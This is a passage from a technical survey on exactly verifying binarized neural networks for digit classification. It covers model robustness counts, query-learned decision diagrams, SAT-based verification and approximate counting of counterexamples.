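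An input with a robustness of 3 appears in only the first three sets, so adding the sizes of all the sets counts it three times. Dividing the total by 2ⁿ gives the average robustness. The sets for the three-input neuron are listed below, with each input written as its values of A, B and C.

| Robustness at least | Positive inputs | Negative inputs | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100, 110, 111 | 000, 001, 011, 101 | 8 |
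| 2 | 110 | 001 | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 |

The model robustness is (8 + 2) / 8 = 1.25. The counts also give the full distribution, with two inputs at a robustness of 2 and the other six at 1. The last nonempty set gives the maximum robustness, which is 2 here.

For a network, each set is represented as an SDD, so counting its members is easy, but computing the next set is hard. With 256 inputs, each round combines an SDD with 256 flipped versions of itself, and the result may be much larger than any of them. The algorithm can therefore be impractical even for a network with a small SDD.

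Shi and colleagues state that computing model robustness is PP-hard. PP is a class of problems that contains NP, and its standard example, which Darwiche calls MajSat, is deciding whether the majority of a circuit's inputs make it output 1. A single input cannot prove that the answer is yes, as it can for satisfiability, which is in NP. Because model robustness is PP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PP, and hence for every problem in NP. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

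### Two networks with similar accuracy

The main case study uses black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Shi and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. Such networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in an image. A 3-by-3 filter moves across the image two pixels at a time and produces a 7-by-7 grid of outputs. A 2-by-2 filter then reduces this grid to 3 by 3, and a final neuron takes the nine remaining values as input.

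No neuron in this design has more than nine inputs, so even a truth table for one would need at most 512 rows. The difficulty is in combining the neurons. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues also build networks from small filters so that they can convert the networks exactly into Boolean circuits.

The two networks differ only in the random seed used for training.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
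|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Model robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| SDD size | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but network 1's model robustness is more than three times as high. The maximum robustness values mean that, for every possible image, changing 27 or fewer well-chosen pixels is enough to reverse network 1's decision, and changing 13 or fewer is enough for network 2. Network 2 also has a much smaller SDD, but we can't conclude from only two networks that those with small circuits tend to have low robustness.

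Model robustness is an average over all 2²⁵⁶ images, almost none of which look like digits. Choosing an image at random is like tossing a coin for each pixel, so a typical image is static, with about half its pixels white. A network that is very robust on static but fragile on digits would therefore still have high model robustness.

The last row of the table shows that on real test images, network 1's average falls from 11.77 to 4.47 and network 2's falls from 3.62 to 2.61. Network 1 is still more robust, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. Model robustness ranked these two networks correctly but overstated how many pixel changes they can withstand on digits. Its definition doesn't guarantee that it would rank another pair correctly.

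The test-image average is more relevant to someone who plans to use one of these networks to read digits, but it depends on the sample, whereas model robustness is an exact property of the network. Neither average guarantees anything about a particular image. Even with an average of 4.47, changing a single pixel could reverse the decision on some digits, so a user who cares about one image would need to compute the robustness of that decision.

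Weighted model counting, which Darwiche describes, could make the average more representative of real images. It assigns a weight to each value of each variable, instead of always using 1, and then multiplies and adds as before. If a pixel's weights were the proportions of training images in which it is white and black, the algorithm would average over images whose pixels have realistic frequencies but are independent. These images would have ink in plausible places but would still lack the connected strokes of a digit.

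High robustness also doesn't mean that a decision is correct. A network that always answers "1" has infinite robustness by definition, and a wrong answer can be as hard to reverse as a right one. The measure counts changed pixels, which may not match what a person would call a small change. Moving a digit one pixel to the left can alter many pixels, so it might change the decision even when the robustness is 10.

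Kennedy and colleagues use compiled neurons to measure a different kind of robustness, the distance between the weighted sum and the threshold. Deciding whether any input falls within a given distance of the threshold is NP-complete in general, but tractable for neurons with a small weight budget. For a classifier that tells 4 from 9, with W = 179, the average distance over all 2⁷⁸⁴ images is 13.35. This average gives some idea of how sensitive the decisions are to changes in the weights. Like model robustness, it has the weakness of counting every possible image equally.

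### What individual pixels can do

Another network that Shi and colleagues compiled distinguishes 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy. They found that if three particular pixels are white, the network outputs "0" regardless of the other 253. In the terms of the previous section, the three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the decision.

One image in eight has all three pixels white, so this fact alone determines the network's answer for 2²⁵³ images, including any that a person would read as a 1. Making these pixels white takes at most three flips and changes any "1" decision to "0", so no image that the network classifies as 1 has a decision robustness above 3, however clearly the digit is drawn. An ordinary test set would reveal this only if it contained a 1 with all three pixels white.

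Kennedy and colleagues found sufficient reasons for their 4-versus-9 classifier that include more pixels and are easier to interpret. For one image of a 4, many of these pixels are black and near the top, where a 9 would usually close its loop. They still conclude that the classifier appears to rely on simple patterns in the training set and has not learned what a digit is.

Shi and colleagues also mapped the pixels that affect the answer in only one direction. This is the monotonicity test from the previous section, applied to each pixel in both directions. It finds the pixels where turning the pixel white can only change the answer to "0", and those where it can only change the answer to "1". If a pixel fails in both directions, turning it white can change the answer either way, depending on the rest of the image.

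For each pixel, the test covers all 2²⁵⁵ pairs of images that differ only at that position. A builder can check the resulting map against what they know about digits. A 0 is usually hollow and a 1 usually has a stroke down the middle, so ink in the centre should favour only "1". If a central pixel violates this expectation, the builder can use the circuit to find two images, identical except for that pixel, in which adding ink changes the answer from "1" to "0".

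## Verifying one region of a binarized network by learning from queries

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to build decision diagrams for a whole BNN with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten output classes, and ran out of time after eight hours. The network is tiny, but every hidden neuron takes all 64 pixels as input. When they considered only images that differ from a given one in at most six pixels, the construction took about three seconds. Such a region is often all that the user cares about, for example when checking whether a few wrong pixels could change how the network classifies one digit.

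In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi proposed a way to get an OBDD for such a region. A learning algorithm reconstructs the decision function from the network's outputs instead of combining the neurons' diagrams, and a SAT solver checks the result.

### Two kinds of query

The method follows a scheme that Dana Angluin introduced in 1987 for learning finite automata. An algorithm has to identify an unknown function f exactly, using two kinds of query:

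- In a membership query, it submits an input x and receives f(x).
- In an equivalence query, it submits a candidate function g. As Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, explains, the reply is either "yes", if g and f are equivalent, or a counterexample, an input on which they differ.

Angluin's scheme suits OBDDs because an OBDD works much like an automaton that reads the features in a fixed order.

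Equivalence queries can be answered here because the true function is the network itself, whereas in most machine learning the true function is unknown. A program answers a membership query by running the network on the input. For an equivalence query, it writes a logical formula satisfied by exactly those inputs in the region on which the candidate diagram and the network disagree. If a SAT solver finds such an input, the algorithm uses it to correct the diagram. If the solver proves that there is none, the diagram is exact on the region.

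The three-input neuron from the first section shows how this works. It fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Let the region be all inputs within two flips of A = B = C = 1, which is every input except A = B = C = 0. The diagram tests C, then A, then B. The neuron outputs 1 at the centre of the region, so the first candidate always outputs 1. (The bookkeeping is simplified.)

| Candidate | Counterexample from the solver | Correction |
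|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 gives 0 | Only A differs from the centre, so test A |
| A | A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 gives 0 | Only B differs from the centre, so test B when A = 1 |
| A ∧ B | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 gives 1 | Only C differs from the previous counterexample, so test C at the root |
| A ∧ B if C = 1; A ∨ B if C = 0 | None | Finished |

The last correction needs some membership queries. The C = 1 side of the diagram keeps the existing tests, but the algorithm has obtained only one output for C = 0. Further queries show that when C = 0, the output is 1 if A = 1 and equals B if A = 0. Merging the two paths where the output equals B gives the four-node diagram from the first section.

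One of these queries was for A = B = C = 0, which is outside the region. The network can be run on any input, but the solver checks for disagreements only inside the region. A learned diagram may therefore be wrong outside its region, although this one happens to be correct everywhere.

The algorithm ran the neuron on seven of the eight inputs, so it saved almost nothing here. It saves much more when the diagram is small and the region is large. Nakamura (2005), in *An efficient query learning algorithm for ordered binary decision diagrams*, gives an algorithm that needs at most n equivalence queries and at most

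2n(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 3n)

membership queries, where n is the number of nodes in the smallest diagram for the chosen order and m is the number of features. For 2,202 nodes and 64 features, that is at most 2,202 equivalence queries and about 29 million membership queries. Running a small network 29 million times is feasible. The equivalence queries are the greater risk, because each is a satisfiability problem that could take exponential time.

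An algorithm that used only membership queries would not need the solver, but Gavaldà and Guijarro (1995) prove in *Learning ordered binary decision diagrams* that finding the smallest diagram in polynomial time requires both membership and equivalence queries unless P = NP. Nakamura (2024) extends the approach in *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* to diagrams with more than two outcomes, which a classifier of all ten digits would need.

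### What the diagram adds to a yes or no

In verification, a counterexample usually means an input in the region that gets the wrong decision. A SAT solver can determine whether one exists without any diagram, but the diagram makes it possible to count them all. Before counting, a program combines the diagram with a second one that accepts only the inputs in the region, because the original diagram may be wrong outside it. The second diagram is small, with on the order of r(m − r) nodes for m features and up to r flips.

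In the example, three of the seven inputs in the region reverse the neuron's decision, namely those with C = 1 and at least one of A and B equal to 0. If all seven are equally likely, the probability of a reversal is 3/7. All three inputs have C = 1, so no input in the region with C = 0 reverses the decision. Zhang and colleagues call such shared values essential features. An essential feature is necessary for a decision, whereas a sufficient reason guarantees it.

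Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, ask similar questions about larger networks. One network with 100 inputs misclassified an average of 882 of the 5,051 images within two flips of a test image, or about 17%. They also counted the errors by digit. When another network misclassified images near an image of a 0, it usually classified them as 2. A region can also contain all the images produced by changing a chosen set of pixels. When they let all 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 0 vary, the network classified all 2²⁸ resulting images as 0. For an image of a 1, some changes to the top row made the network classify it as 4.

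They argue that counting counterexamples is more useful than checking whether one exists, because nearly every network has some counterexample close to a typical input and because safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify failure rates. This argument is persuasive if the changes to the input come from random noise. But an attacker needs only one counterexample and will search for it, so a low count gives little protection.

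The count also depends heavily on the radius. With 64 pixels, 704,494,193 images are within seven flips of a given image, and 88% of them are exactly seven flips away, so a single failure rate for the region mostly describes those images. But a diagram that is exact for seven flips is also exact for fewer, so a user can compute the rate separately at each distance.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

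Shih and colleagues tested the method on a network with five hidden neurons that distinguishes 0 from 8 in 8-by-8 black-and-white images with 94% accuracy. Like the networks in the previous section, this one keeps the weights learned with sigmoids, which suggests that "binarized" refers to the neurons' outputs. Zhang and colleagues still treat it as a BNN, although their own tool assumes weights of +1 or −1.

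The table shows results for the learning method from their 2023 comparison. The regions surround an image of a 0, an image of an 8, and a drawing of a smiling face, which the network classifies as 0. The time limit was eight hours.

| Maximum flips | Images in region | Digit 0 | Digit 8 | Smiling face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 679,121 | 1 node, 1.5 s | 1 node, 1.3 s | 6,048 nodes, 3,481 s |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 1 node, 1.7 s | 243 nodes, 121 s | 12,297 nodes, 25,645 s |
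| 6 | 83,278,001 | 509 nodes, 437 s | 765 nodes, 606 s | Timed out |
| 7 | 704,494,193 | 2,202 nodes, 2,210 s | 2,431 nodes, 3,231 s | Timed out |

A diagram with one node consists only of an output, so the network classifies every image in the region the same way. The decision robustness is therefore 6 for the digit 0 and 5 for the digit 8. For the smiling face it is 2, because the diagram already has 258 nodes at a radius of two flips.

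The method is fast when every input in the region gets the same decision, because the solver can confirm the first candidate. When there are counterexamples, the algorithm has to work out the boundary between the two decisions, and the running time rises quickly. For the smiling face, the average time per node rose from about a tenth of a second at two flips to about two seconds at five, so the equivalence queries apparently became harder as well as more numerous.

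### Building the diagram from the network's structure

The learning method uses little information about how the network computes its output. BDD4BNN, the 2021 tool from the previous section, instead builds the diagrams from the rule that each neuron fires when at least k of its inputs have favourable values. It starts with a diagram of the region and works through the network layer by layer, considering only the combinations of values that the previous layer can produce from inputs in the region.

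The construction can be infeasible without this restriction. For one network with 100 inputs and a radius of two flips, BNNQuanalyst, the 2023 version of the tool, took 0.42 seconds with the restriction and timed out after eight hours without it.

The 2021 paper compared the two approaches on different networks. The learning method took 403 seconds for the network with five hidden neurons at a radius of six flips, and BDD4BNN took about three seconds for a larger network. The 2023 comparison is fairer because both methods ran on the same network. BNNQuanalyst finished every case in about half a second or less, including those where the learning method timed out. For the smiling face at five flips, it took 0.09 seconds, while the learning method took more than seven hours.

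The learning method can be used with any classifier for which a solver can answer the equivalence queries, whereas BNNQuanalyst depends on the two-valued weights. For BNNs, though, there seems to be little reason to choose the learning method over building the diagram directly.

### Searching for a single counterexample

Checking whether a counterexample exists doesn't require a diagram. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first exact encoding of a deep neural network as a Boolean formula. The formula has a variable for each neuron's output and constraints that make the variable true exactly when the neuron fires. To verify a region, a SAT solver searches for a solution to this formula with two added conditions: the input is in the region and the decision is wrong. Any solution is a counterexample, and a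 proof that no solution exists verifies the decision throughout the region. Decision robustness is the smallest radius with a counterexample, which can be found by repeating the check with a larger radius each time.

These formulas can be very large. Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of conditions where at least one must be true, and expressing "at least k of n" as clauses takes many extra variables. For one network with 100 inputs, Zhang and colleagues report a formula with 717,590 variables and 1.3 million clauses.

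*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) avoids this by using a solver that works with the counting rule directly. Take a neuron that fires when at least three of its five inputs are 1. If the solver has assumed that the neuron doesn't fire, and two inputs are already 1, it can immediately set the other three to 0. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach scales to networks with thousands of neurons.

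A user must also be able to trust the solver. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but if the solver reports that none exists, a bug could be the reason. Yang and colleagues therefore built a solver that writes out a proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. On 125 robustness queries with no counterexample, it produced checked proofs for 124 (99%) within the time limit, compared with 62% for the best earlier tools. The checks also exposed a subtle bug in their solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

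Certified solving could also benefit the learning method, which ends when a solver finds no input in the region on which the diagram and the network disagree. A checked proof that no such input exists would certify the whole diagram for the region.

Other tools verify ordinary networks, whose neurons output real numbers, by calculating bounds on each layer's possible outputs. They scale to much larger networks than the methods for BNNs. However, Yang and colleagues point out that entrants in the annual verification competition have repeatedly given incorrect answers, and that these tools had no fully verified proof checker. The tools also focus on yes/no questions.

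### Estimating the number of counterexamples

Approximate counting is a compromise between finding one counterexample and building a diagram of them all. The program adds random parity constraints to the formula, each requiring the number of 1s among some of the variables to be odd, or to be even. Each constraint removes about half the remaining solutions. When few enough remain, a solver lists them. If s solutions remain after t constraints, the estimated total is s × 2^t.

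In the three-input example, requiring an even number of 1s among A and B leaves one of the three counterexamples, so the estimate is 2. Requiring an odd number leaves two, so the estimate is 4. Real tools repeat the procedure to make a bad estimate unlikely. With the usual settings, the result is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%.

Zhang and colleagues compared BNNQuanalyst with NPAQ, an approximate counter for BNNs, on 360 tasks with a radius of two to four flips. BNNQuanalyst solved all of them exactly. NPAQ solved 294 within eight hours each, and its estimates were all within 20% of the true count, much better than its guarantee. For one network at four flips, NPAQ estimated an average of 1,016,050 wrong images in 4,090 seconds. BNNQuanalyst computed the exact average, 996,677, in 707 seconds on one processor core.

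Exact counting was therefore faster and more precise on these tasks, but the diagrams grow quickly with the radius. At a radius of five flips, BNNQuanalyst completed only 95 of 120 constructions, even with 39 parallel workers. The rest ran out of time or memory.

Yang and colleagues have since improved approximate counting by giving the counter a solver that handles the neurons' rules directly. On 960 queries, their counter produced certified results for 827 (86%), compared with 41 (4%) for the earlier certified tool. Most of the improvement is in checking the certificates. The earlier counter finished 663 of the counts, but its certificates had to record the values of very many extra variables, and few could be checked in time. A certificate shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly, given its random choices, but the count is still an estimate with the same margin of error.

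### Scale against the range of questions

An exact count has to include every counterexample, whereas a search can stop at the first. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the resulting trade-off, in which solvers can handle larger networks but tractable circuits support more kinds of queries. Zhang and colleagues also concede that BDD4BNN may do worse than SAT-based methods on yes/no questions.

In *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, a talk from around 2019, Narodytska gives rough limits on network size, apparently measured in parameters: 200,000 for SAT solving with very small regions, 51,000 for approximate counting and 10,000 for compilation. BDD4BNN has since raised the compilation limit for small regions. Its largest network has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 50 neurons and 47,200 weights. Construction took an average of 17 seconds at four flips and about 400 seconds at five.

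Compiling the whole input space remained much harder. BDD4BNN could not compile the network at the start of this section, which has only 740 weights. It compiled a network with 3,392 weights whole in 28 seconds, but that network has only 16 inputs. The most inputs it could handle was 36, in a network with hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons. That compilation took about three hours and 153 million nodes, and the network classified only 27% of test digits correctly.

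Building the diagram takes most of the time, even for a region. In one set of tasks, BNNQuanalyst averaged 1,285 seconds per task, with less than five spent counting. The choice of compiler can make a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues tried to build diagrams from the Boolean formulas that NPAQ produces, all 12 attempts timed out after eight hours. Building the diagrams directly from the same networks took between a third of a second and half an hour.

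Another option is to train networks that are easier to analyse, as Kennedy and colleagues did for single neurons. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (2020) describes reasoning about large BNNs as the main bottleneck for all logic-based methods and proposes changes to the architecture and training. In her talk, Narodytska reports results from allowing weights of 0, which remove connections, training neurons to keep the same output throughout the region, and penalising large weights. Together, these changes reduced a BNN from about 600,000 nonzero weights to 34,000 and its formula from about 3 million clauses to 50,000, while accuracy rose from 74% to about 80%.
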